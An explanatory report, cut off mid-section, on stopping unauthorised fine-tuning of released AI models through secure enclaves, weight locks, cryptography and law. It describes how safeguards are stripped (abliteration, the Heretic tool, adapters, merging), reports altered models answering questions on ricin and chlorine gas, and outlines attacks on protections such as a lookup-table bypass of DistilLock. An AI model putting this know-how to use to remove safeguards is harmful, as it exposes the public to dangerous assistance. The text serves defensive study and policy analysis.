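# Preventing unauthorised fine-tuning of released AI models: hardware protection, origin checks and law

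## What fine-tuning a released model involves, and when it is unauthorised

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a small amount of new data. Companies use it to adapt a general language model to tasks such as contract drafting or customer support, and most of it is harmless. But it can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or teach the model skills its developer did not want it to have. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for this and step in, but it has little control once it has handed the model out. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that recipients can change such a model however they like, use it without oversight and pass on copies that cannot be recalled.

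To prevent unauthorised fine-tuning, developers could encrypt a model so that it runs only inside protected hardware, or build locks into the model or the chip. Investigators could trace altered copies to their source, and courts could punish the people who make or spread them. Critics argue that such barriers do more harm than they prevent, since much of a model's usefulness comes from the freedom to modify it. How well these measures work depends on what fine-tuning involves, how much it costs and who does it.

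### Weights and the ways of changing them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, roughly three quarters of an English word), and a training program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights determine what the model can do. Fine-tuning resumes this process with different examples, so anyone who can read and change the weights can retrain the model. The mathematics is the same whether or not the retraining is welcome.

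Retraining every weight takes a lot of memory. Most people instead use a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If one block of the model is a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers, the adapter learns two smaller grids, 8,000 by 16 and 16 by 8,000, whose product is a correction to the whole block. This means training 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed "uncensored" models, meaning models without working safeguards, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Of the 562 whose makers said how they had trained them, 523 were made with adapters or similarly efficient methods and only 27 by retraining a model in full.

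Other alterations need no training run. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and the merged model tends to answer harmful questions at a rate between those of its parents. Lin and colleagues describe one that answered 58% of harmful test questions, where one parent answered 85% and the other 47%. Abliteration edits the weights directly so that a model stops refusing. It works because refusals depend largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which an edit can suppress. In samples of a dozen models per method, Lin and colleagues found that abliterated models answered 68% of harmful questions, against 13% for the models they came from. Fine-tuned models answered 78%, against 21% for their originals. The samples are small, and a program counted refusals by matching stock phrases, but differences of that size leave little doubt that abliteration and fine-tuning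 both make models refuse less.

A derivative is a model made by changing another model's weights, by any method. Distillation does not produce a derivative, because it trains one model on the outputs of another without accessing or changing the original's weights. A person can do this through an ordinary customer account, so encrypting the weights does not prevent it. Encryption also does not prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing its weights.

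### Three forms of release

What a recipient can alter depends first on how the developer lets the model out.

| Form of release | What the recipient holds | What the recipient can change | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An account on the developer's service | Prompts; sometimes the training data, through a fine-tuning service | Yes |
| Encrypted release | A file that only approved hardware can decrypt | Prompts, and whatever else the protected software allows | In part, by refusing further keys |
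| Open weights | The weights in readable form | Everything | No |

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's machines. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used these services to elicit harmful behaviour from closed models. But the developer sees the data and can refuse it. It can also correct its own mistakes. After outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

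Developers cannot correct open-weight models in this way. Casper and colleagues compare that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month, whose existing copies nobody can recall. Developers often ship open models with filters that screen inputs and outputs, but a user who controls the machine can switch them off.

Under encrypted release, the customer runs the model on its own machine, but the weights are readable only inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor that keeps code and data isolated even from the machine's owner. The customer therefore cannot merge or abliterate them. The developer decides whether the customer can fine-tune the model, since the software inside the enclave could offer a controlled form of training or none. Casper and colleagues call this arrangement hardware locking and treat it as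 a possible stage on the way to an open release. They doubt that it will help outside niche uses, because it requires specialised hardware that poorer developers and users may not have.

### Against the licence, against the controls, against the law

People who call a derivative "unauthorised" may mean any of several things, and the meanings come apart in practice.

Fine-tuning may be called unauthorised because it breaches the licence, the terms on which the developer offers the model. Lin and colleagues found 98 uncensored open models used in 52 commercial web applications. The licences of 25 of those models ruled out commercial use. The other 73 did not, but Lin and colleagues checked no other licence terms. A licence that permits any modification also permits the removal of safeguards, even if the developer does not want them removed.

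"Unauthorised" can also mean that the developer gave no technical permission, so someone had to get round a control. This sense doesn't apply to open weights, because the developer has left no control to get round. It does apply to a customer who extracts the weights from an enclave. A customer who slips disguised harmful examples past the checks of a fine-tuning service is a mixed case, because the service technically permits the training by accepting the data and running it, but the customer has broken the terms of use.

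The law can also forbid an alteration that the licence allows and the hardware does not prevent. Many countries outlaw sexual images of children, whether or not they are photographs, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for generating such images. No licence can make this lawful. Conversely, breaching a licence may entitle the developer to claim damages without being a crime.

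Much of the fine-tuning that alarms policymakers is therefore not unauthorised in any of these senses. In most places, a hobbyist who abliterates a permissively licensed model and uses it to write violent fiction has not breached a licence, bypassed a control or broken a law. A developer that objects has to write a stricter licence, withhold the weights or persuade a legislature to change the law.

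### What the alteration costs

A rule of thumb gives the computing work of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process any one token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out and applying the correction takes about four more.

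Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^18 operations, one two-millionth as many. The number of parameters cancels out, so this ratio depends only on the two amounts of text. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the original training takes about 475 years and the fine-tuning about two hours. An adapter reduces the fine-tuning computation by perhaps a third, because the original weights need no corrections.

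The formula leaves out the labour of finding data, the failed attempts and the testing. Costs in practice are still low. Even for models that resist thousands of steps of retraining, Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they say it is unclear how much the need for suitable data limits attackers. At the upper end, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's summary of a September 2026 analysis by the AI company Anthropic, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. GLM-5.3 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai).

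For the biggest models, running the altered version costs more than the fine-tuning. An altered GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That limits casual users, but the unaltered model is just as hard to run, and anyone who can afford to run it can afford to fine-tune it.

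### How much of it happens

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, published in The Irish Times, describes a 2026 test by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company. The Financial Times used Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of refusals, to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model discussed lethal doses of ricin, which the original had refused to do. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded room, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Such a test shows that the refusals have been removed, but it does not measure how accurate or useful the answers are, which is harder to do.

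Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used the program to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and an independent count gives some reason for caution about the number of models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the security company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original uncensored models, made by any method, on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. About 1,500 of them appeared after Heretic's release in late 2025, and a little over half of those, roughly 800, were identifiable as made with Heretic. Some makers do not name their tools, and Weidmann was speaking later, which could explain part of the gap, but his total probably also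 includes repackaged copies. The download figure is an even rougher measure, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

The number of abliterated models is growing. Hugging Face listed about 600 in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. By October, a search there for "abliterated" returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Garcia and colleagues found around 89 new original abliterated models a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and around 338 a month afterwards. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

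However, most entries in these surveys are compressed copies rather than distinct models. They store the same weights at lower precision so that they fit on a home computer. Garcia and colleagues counted 8,164 such copies, or 2.4 for each original, and three accounts had produced 52% of them. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its 936 repackaged models still exist elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that a language model sorted the entries in a single pass with no human check, and that the survey did not cover private collections or Chinese hosting sites. The totals could therefore be too high or too low.

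The number of new applications built on uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic existed, and Garcia and colleagues connect it with Ollama, a program that lets a developer install a model with one command. If they are right, then even before Heretic, most users were held back more by the difficulty of running an uncensored model than by the difficulty of making one.

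### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

Nearly all of this activity removes something from a model. Adding something is a different task, and a barrier that works well against one may work poorly against the other.

A model gains most of its knowledge in the main training run, and the developer then teaches it, fairly superficially, which requests to decline. Abliteration removes the refusals but adds no knowledge. It is all an attacker needs if the model has already learned the subject; otherwise, the edited model will attempt an answer and get it wrong. GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. In Anthropic's tests, reported by Tom's Hardware, it built complete attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. The published version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's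 own models, but after abliteration it refused only 6% of them. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous, so independent replication would be useful, but the fall in refusals is consistent with what Lin and colleagues measured across many smaller models.

Teaching a model something new takes more text. If a field needs 10 billion tokens of specialist text instead of the 10 million in the example above, the work rises a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^21 operations, or about 2,000 hours on the same chip. A company could easily pay for that, and a determined individual could too. Collecting 10 billion tokens of competent writing on a dangerous subject would probably be harder.

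This asymmetry is why some developers, including OpenAI with its gpt-oss models, leave hazardous material out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out whole fields of science remains fairly effective after later tampering, while filtering for attitudes, such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse, does not. Results are mixed even for the sciences, since one team found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. Filtering can also be bypassed without retraining. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago also told the Financial Times that a model never trained on dangerous material may fail to detect when someone is using it for harm.

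Encryption blocks both kinds of alteration as long as the hardware stays secure, because each requires access to the weights. Filtering the training data works only against adding knowledge, and safeguards designed to survive retraining target one kind or the other, with varying success. A jailbreak gets past a model's refusals however the model is released. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a British AI security firm, got the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions by tampering only with its standing instructions.

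### Who alters models

Most of the makers are hobbyists. In the 10a Labs survey, 61% had published only one model. They want uncensored fiction, sexual role-play or a chatbot that does not lecture, and some have political reasons. Weidmann told NPR that he objects to a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". He is working to keep Heretic available if hosting sites start removing such models.

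Firms now offer uncensored models too. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models through one service, commissioned an uncensored version of a model by the French company Mistral and reports that it refuses 2.2% of requests. Hobbyists then repackaged that version 73 times. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration sells an altered GLM-5.3. The start-up presents the service as a tool for security teams that need to imitate attackers. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, it had no robust check on who its customers were at launch. Firms matter to the policy argument because they have an address, a bank account and something to lose in court, while most hobbyists are hard even to identify.

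Criminals appear mostly to use what others have made. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Some advertised services for writing malicious code, and others taught newcomers to build their own. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Estimates of the share of all use that is criminal depend heavily on who classifies it. Garcia and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,643 GitHub applications and labelled 25% explicitly malicious. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had human reviewers read 229 such applications and put 14 of them, or 6%, in that class. The two teams used different criteria, and neither count includes applications that aren't on GitHub.

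States are the hardest makers to detect. Neither survey identifies one, and neither could easily have done so, because Garcia and colleagues did not try to establish who was behind any account, and an intelligence service that retrains a model has no reason to publish the result. States are also best placed to add knowledge to a model, which is expensive, and to attack protective hardware in their own laboratories. A barrier that would stop most of the thousand or so known makers might not delay a state for long.

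## The case for releasing models only inside secure enclaves

Many organisations want to run AI models on their own machines. Hospitals, banks and government departments often have to keep their data on their own premises, and Google Cloud points out that this has kept them from using the latest models. Giving them readable weights would solve this, but the developer would lose control of the model. An encrypted release lets these customers run the model on site without giving them weights they can retrain.

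The strongest argument for releasing models only inside secure enclaves is that it prevents alteration, while other measures make alteration harder or punish it afterwards. A safeguard trained into open weights has to withstand every retraining method that anyone thinks of, whereas encryption keeps people from accessing the weights. The developer can also correct some mistakes after release by issuing a repaired version and no longer supplying keys for the old one.

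Secure enclaves also protect models against theft, and security specialists already recommend them for that reason. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, cites a report by the research institute RAND that strongly recommends enclaves for any model valuable or dangerous enough that states might try to steal it. *Confidential Inference Systems* is the most detailed public design for running a model inside an enclave, but it sets out principles and does not describe a working product.

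### From encrypted file to answer

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a hospital. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The hospital downloads the encrypted file, which cannot be used for training because it looks like random data. Altering the file does not help either, since common encryption methods include a check that fails if the data has changed.

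The manufacturer built a secret signing key into the hospital's processor. Staff can have the chip sign a statement about the software it is running, but they cannot read the key or control what the statement says. When they start an enclave, the processor sets aside a region of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operating system never receives. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, since anyone could otherwise use them to watch the program run.

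Next, the processor measures the software in the enclave by computing a hash, a short number calculated from the whole program. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that loads and runs any model and contains no secrets of its own, so the developer and the hospital can both read the source code, compile it themselves and check that they get the same file.

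The enclave now has to obtain the decryption key, in an exchange called remote attestation:

1. The enclave opens a secure connection to the developer's key server.
2. It generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and the measurement of the software.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
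4. If both are in order, the server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave that holds the private key can open the reply.

Most attempts at fine-tuning fail at this exchange. The hospital's staff could write an enclave program that includes a training routine or saves the decrypted weights to disk. The processor would run it, but its measurement would not be on the approved list, so the server would not release the key. The staff also could not use a signed statement copied from an approved enclave, because they would lack the private key needed to decrypt the server's reply.

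After receiving the key, the approved program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, processes the hospital's prompts and returns text. It has no command for training or for exporting weights. Customers can't train an adapter in the usual way either, because that requires passing errors backwards through the original weights. But if the program accepted adapters from outside, a customer could build one by trial and error, changing a few numbers at random and keeping the changes that made the model refuse less. The program should therefore load only adapters that the developer has signed.

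The key server becomes the most sensitive part of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the server runs in an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can rewrite the access rules and decrypt the model. The developer must also remove old programs from the approved list, or a customer could run one with a known flaw, obtain the key legitimately and use the flaw to extract the weights. An attacker can also keep a copy of the encrypted file for years in the hope that the key leaks, which would make the model open-weight.

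The developer's power to withdraw a model is also limited. Once an enclave has the key, it can keep running until someone restarts it, unless the approved program requires regular renewal. A site with no outside connection needs its own key server, which the developer cannot switch off remotely. In either case, the protection depends on the secrets stored in the chip staying secure even when a customer can physically take it apart, and whether they do is disputed.

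### Fine-tuning with the developer's approval

The developer can allow fine-tuning by approving another enclave program with a training routine. The hospital would send its examples into the enclave, where the program would train an adapter and encrypt it so that only the approved inference program could load it. The hospital would get a model adapted to its records without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention fine-tuning on private data as a possible use of enclaves, but their paper does not describe how to design it.

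A developer can read and judge fine-tuning examples on its own servers but not inside a private enclave, where an automatic filter has to judge them instead, perhaps with a test of the finished adapter before the program activates it. Harmful examples that look innocent might pass both checks. The developer could insist on reading the data, but a hospital would then lose the privacy it wanted from the enclave. Approved fine-tuning therefore gives the developer control over the method of training but only partial control over its content.

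Some researchers instead use enclaves to let customers check that a provider has fine-tuned a model honestly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which training runs at full speed on the provider's ordinary accelerators and a processor enclave verifies parts of the work afterwards. This suits a provider that trusts its own machines. It would not protect the weights on a customer's machine, because the accelerators hold them unprotected.

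### Models spread over many chips

Processor enclaves existed before the current generation of AI. Intel's older system, SGX, isolates a single program. The newer ones, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Ordinary AI software can run inside a virtual machine with few changes, but this approach puts far more code inside the protected area, and any of that code may contain a flaw.

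Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips, so they need protection too. A GPU in confidential mode measures its own software as it starts up. It then sets up an encrypted session with the driver in the processor's enclave and produces a signed attestation report, as NVIDIA describes. The processor enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them over. The GPU decrypts them in memory that the host computer cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the GPU obtains the key directly and the processor only passes on encrypted data. An older type of accelerator with no confidential mode can be attached to a processor enclave, but they say this is not fully secure because the data travels to it unencrypted.

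A frontier model is too big for one GPU. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills 1,000 gigabytes, and an NVIDIA B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone need six B200s. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, so the enclave has to cover both the chips and the links between them. The developer's key server also needs attestation for every GPU, because one unprotected chip would expose its share of the weights.

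Hardware support for secure enclaves has grown with each generation. NVIDIA extended its protection to systems of eight GPUs with the Hopper generation, using either Intel or AMD processors. GPUs in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypt traffic on the fast links between them. VentureBeat reports that the next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection in a rack, and names AMD's Helios as an alternative based on open standards.

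Confidential computing is harder across separate machines. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually would, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. They did not measure the effect on performance, but it could matter for models that run across several machines.

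### What the protection costs

Customers will not accept an encrypted release if it makes the model much slower. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the slowdown anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that confidential mode reduced the output of NVIDIA H100 GPUs by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured larger losses on a single H100 rented from Google. Output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second for a small model, Mistral-7B, and from 994 to 820 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model also reached its maximum load with fewer simultaneous users.

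Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that much of the difference comes from software. They compared the same machine with protection on and off.

| Source | Hardware and task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering prompts | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
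| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

(The percentages for Wang and colleagues are shares of normal output. They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential figure.)

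In confidential mode, the GPU does arithmetic at normal speed, but communication with it is slower. Each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software also tends to leave the GPU idle while waiting for encrypted data to return, and Asad and Grunseid had to modify the software to prevent this.

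Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead that is harder to reduce, because software can cut the amount of traffic but not the work of encrypting what remains. This overhead occurs mostly while the model reads the prompt, so the percentage loss is smaller for longer answers. With eight GPUs, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Training involves much more traffic between GPUs, so approved fine-tuning has a higher overhead than ordinary use.

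These figures should be treated with some caution. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and their best results depend on software changes that are not yet standard. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance, which is consistent with their results, but NVIDIA makes the hardware. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, did not investigate the source of the delay they measured. Even their result means buying about 120 GPUs to do the work of 100. A bank or ministry that already wants a frontier model on its premises could probably afford that, and with well-tuned software it might need only three or four extra GPUs per 100.

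### Who uses it

The clearest commercial example is Google's Gemini. Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that companies would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. NVIDIA has since said that customers can deploy it, credits confidential computing with making this possible, and names government, healthcare and finance as the main markets. According to IT-Online, confidential computing protects sensitive code in the Gemini models, the customer's prompts and any data used for fine-tuning.

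The Gemini example shows that a leading developer is willing to put a closed model in a customer's building under these conditions, but it does not yet show that the protection withstands a customer determined to extract the weights. The announcements come from the companies selling the product, and the customers they describe are mostly worried about their own data.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises a product for frontier developers who want to run their models on other companies' infrastructure. NVIDIA has also announced a preview of protected virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs on Google's public cloud.

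Casper and colleagues doubted that hardware locking would spread beyond niche uses, because it needs specialised equipment. That objection is weaker for the largest models, since anyone who can run one probably already owns or rents data-centre GPUs, and recent ones include a confidential mode. It remains strong for small models, because a hobbyist with a gaming PC or a university with older GPUs could not use an encrypted release that required an H100 or a B200.

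### Disguised weights on ordinary chips

Keeping only a small part of the work inside an enclave is one way to support cheaper machines. Many devices have a processor enclave but no protected GPU. Running a whole language model in such an enclave is about fifty times slower, according to *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025). Their system scrambles the weights, then sends most of the work to an ordinary GPU.

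DistilLock is designed for distilling a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student" on the customer's device. The developer wants the customer to have the student without being able to copy the teacher.

The developer disguises the weights by putting them in a secret order. Suppose one step of the teacher multiplies the list (2, 5, 7) by the weights (10, 20, 30) and adds the results, giving 20 + 100 + 210 = 330. The developer delivers the weights in the order (30, 10, 20). Using them with the original list gives the wrong answer, 60 + 50 + 140 = 250. If the enclave rearranges the list in the same way, to (7, 2, 5), the answer is again 210 + 20 + 100 = 330.

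In the full model, x is a list of thousands of numbers that represents a token, W is a grid of weights and π is a grid that rearranges the list. The developer delivers πᵀW, where πᵀ reverses the rearrangement, and the enclave supplies xπ. The GPU multiplies them:

(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The result is correct because ππᵀ has no effect. A list of d numbers has d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), far too many to guess. Each layer passes its result to the next in the same secret order, so the enclave only has to act at the start. It performs 0.44% of the operations for a model with 3 billion parameters and 1.11% for one with 1.5 billion.

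Mohanty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could train a working copy from the scrambled weights, using 1,000 examples for each task. Models trained from the real weights were on average 1.69 times as accurate as models trained from random numbers. Models trained from the scrambled weights were 0.98 times as accurate as those trained from random numbers, so the scrambled weights did not help the attacker.

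However, the system's equations suggest a better attack. The enclave sends the rearranged list for each token to the ordinary GPU, where the customer can record it, and the secret order never changes. An authorised customer could feed every token in the vocabulary through the enclave once, save the results in a table and use the table instead of the enclave. Because the other layers already work with rearranged lists, the customer would then have a complete teacher model that could be retrained like any other, without learning the original order. Mohanty and colleagues did not test this attack, though they accept that new attacks could weaken the protection. As published, DistilLock appears to protect the teacher against theft of the file but not against an authorised customer.

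The student is also unprotected. The customer can read its weights and so can fine-tune it freely. A developer using this method would have to be comfortable with whatever the student had learned.

### Control without an enclave

Cryptographers would prefer not to rely on hardware. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a purely mathematical solution would have to achieve. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that anyone could download a model and run it locally, its owner could charge for use, and it would work properly only with the owner's permission.

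For each input x, the user sends the owner h(x), a value tied to the input that need not reveal it. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key k to calculate a permission token:

pₓ = σ(h(x), k)

The user then runs the controlled model on the input and the token together. If M is the original model and d measures the difference between two answers, the controlled model M′ has to meet these conditions:

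- With a valid token, d(M′(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε₁, so the answer is almost as good as the original.
- With an invalid token p, d(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, so the answer is noticeably worse.
- Running M′ takes at most (1 + ε₃) times as long as running M.

It must also resist an attacker who can read and change every number in M′ and has seen a limited number of authorised answers. The attacker must not be able to build a working model that needs no tokens, or to forge a token for a new input. These conditions are much harder to meet than an enclave's, because an enclave hides the weights from the attacker.

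An attacker can find a simple password check in the code and delete it, so the permission system has to be mixed into the model's calculations so deeply that removing it would ruin the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for such models. Roughly, this technique would rewrite a program so that reading the code revealed nothing useful about how it works. No one can yet do this for a program anywhere near the size of a language model, and Cheng and colleagues expect a full solution to take years of research. Their first practical version, OML 1.0, relies on fingerprints to catch unauthorised use after it happens.

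No scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because such an attacker could learn to imitate the model. In an idealised setting, the number of answers the attacker needs grows with the complexity of the model and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. A developer that uses enclaves can slow imitation by limiting how many answers each customer receives.

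Another approach, homomorphic encryption, keeps the weights encrypted even during the calculation. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get the correct answer in encrypted form. A customer could in principle run a whole model this way on an ordinary machine, with no readable weights in its memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that fully homomorphic encryption is not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. One reason is that each operation on encrypted data requires many calculations on very large numbers. Each operation also adds a small random error, and these errors build up, especially through repeated multiplication. Before they make the answer unusable, the computer has to run a slow step to reduce them. A language model has dozens of layers and performs billions of multiplications for every token. It also uses functions that the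 encrypted version has to approximate with long chains of additions and multiplications.

Even a fast version would leave customers dependent on the developer, because the answers come out encrypted with the developer's key and have to be sent back for decryption. In many of these systems, customers could also add their own encrypted changes to the encrypted weights. To control fine-tuning, the developer would then have to detect answers from altered models and refuse to decrypt them. An enclave decrypts the model locally and returns a readable answer, and it is the only one of these methods that developers can use for large models today.

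### Weights that are already public

Enclaves protect only weights that have never been published in readable form. Zhipu AI could release a future version of GLM only inside enclaves, but the existing copies of GLM-5.3 would remain on other people's machines, along with the altered versions. The same is true of every Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss model released so far. A company can run a public model inside an enclave to protect its own data, but this does not stop others from fine-tuning another copy.

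A developer has to choose an encrypted release before it publishes the weights. Someone who cannot alter the encrypted model can still alter the best open model, so the benefit of encryption depends partly on how far the open model lags behind the encrypted one. A single leak would have the same effect as publication, because whoever extracted the weights could post them online, and the developer could not recall them by changing the key server.

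## The case for locks in the model or the chip

Once someone gets a readable copy of a model out of an enclave, the copy works for anyone who has it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should therefore lock the model as well as the machine. People can copy and inspect a locked model, but it either doesn't work without a key or costs far more than usual to retrain.

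A key is also easier to protect than a whole model. It can be as small as a few thousand bits or a few per cent of the weights, so a secure enclave can readily store it.

### Shuffled values

Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward module, which expands the list of numbers that represents a token, applies a simple function to each number and then compresses the list again. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts a lock in the middle of one such module. The developer divides some of the expanded values into groups of 16 and chooses a secret order for each group. It then rearranges the weights of the compression step to match, much as DistilLock does. In *LLA*, though, a modified accelerator that stores the key shuffles the values, so the model gives wrong answers on an ordinary chip.

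The shuffling circuit consists of two-way switches. Each switch either passes two values straight through or swaps them, depending on one bit of the key. A group of 16 values needs seven columns of eight switches, which takes 56 key bits, or 3.5 per value. Locking 2,048 values therefore takes 7,168 key bits, and it adds less than 0.1% to the computing work.

Language models tolerate a lot of random damage, so the choice of values matters. LLA targets those that produce outliers, abnormally large numbers on which a model depends heavily. An attacker could then concentrate on restoring those few values, so Li and colleagues mix the selected values together before the shuffle. Each one then carries a little of every outlier. If X is the module's input, σ the simple function, W₁ and W₂ the weights of the two steps, R the mixing and K the secret shuffle, the module calculates:

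Y = σ(XW₁) · R · K · (KᵀRᵀW₂)

The developer publishes W₁, R and the product in brackets, and the accelerator supplies K. If the key is right, KKᵀ and RRᵀ cancel out and the module produces its original output; otherwise the values stay scrambled.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can read every published weight, query a working copy and use a small part of the training data, but who cannot read the key in the chip or run other models on the chip. Their strongest attack used gradient descent, the method used to train models, to search for the key. It restored up to 86% of the locked values to their correct positions when there were 256 of them, but at most 38% when there were 8,192. Each attempt had two hours on one workstation GPU, which is very little computing power for a company or a state.

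They also accept that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked block. This might not take much computing power, because the locked module in the smallest model they tested has only about 57 million of the roughly 4 billion weights, and the attacker already has the rest.

The design also depends on hiding the shuffled values from the chip's owner. Anyone can calculate the unshuffled values from the published weights, so an owner who could see the shuffled ones could compare the two and work out the key. Li and colleagues argue that their circuit leaves little to probe, but they tested the lock on an ordinary GPU and have only designed the accelerator.

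### Missing patterns

Any grid of numbers is the sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and a standard calculation finds them in order of importance. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the four most important patterns from each grid of weights. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, storing these patterns takes 4 × (4,000 + 4,000) = 32,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the numbers in the grid. Without them, the language model GPT-2 completed a sentence with the letter "a" and a quotation mark, repeatedly.

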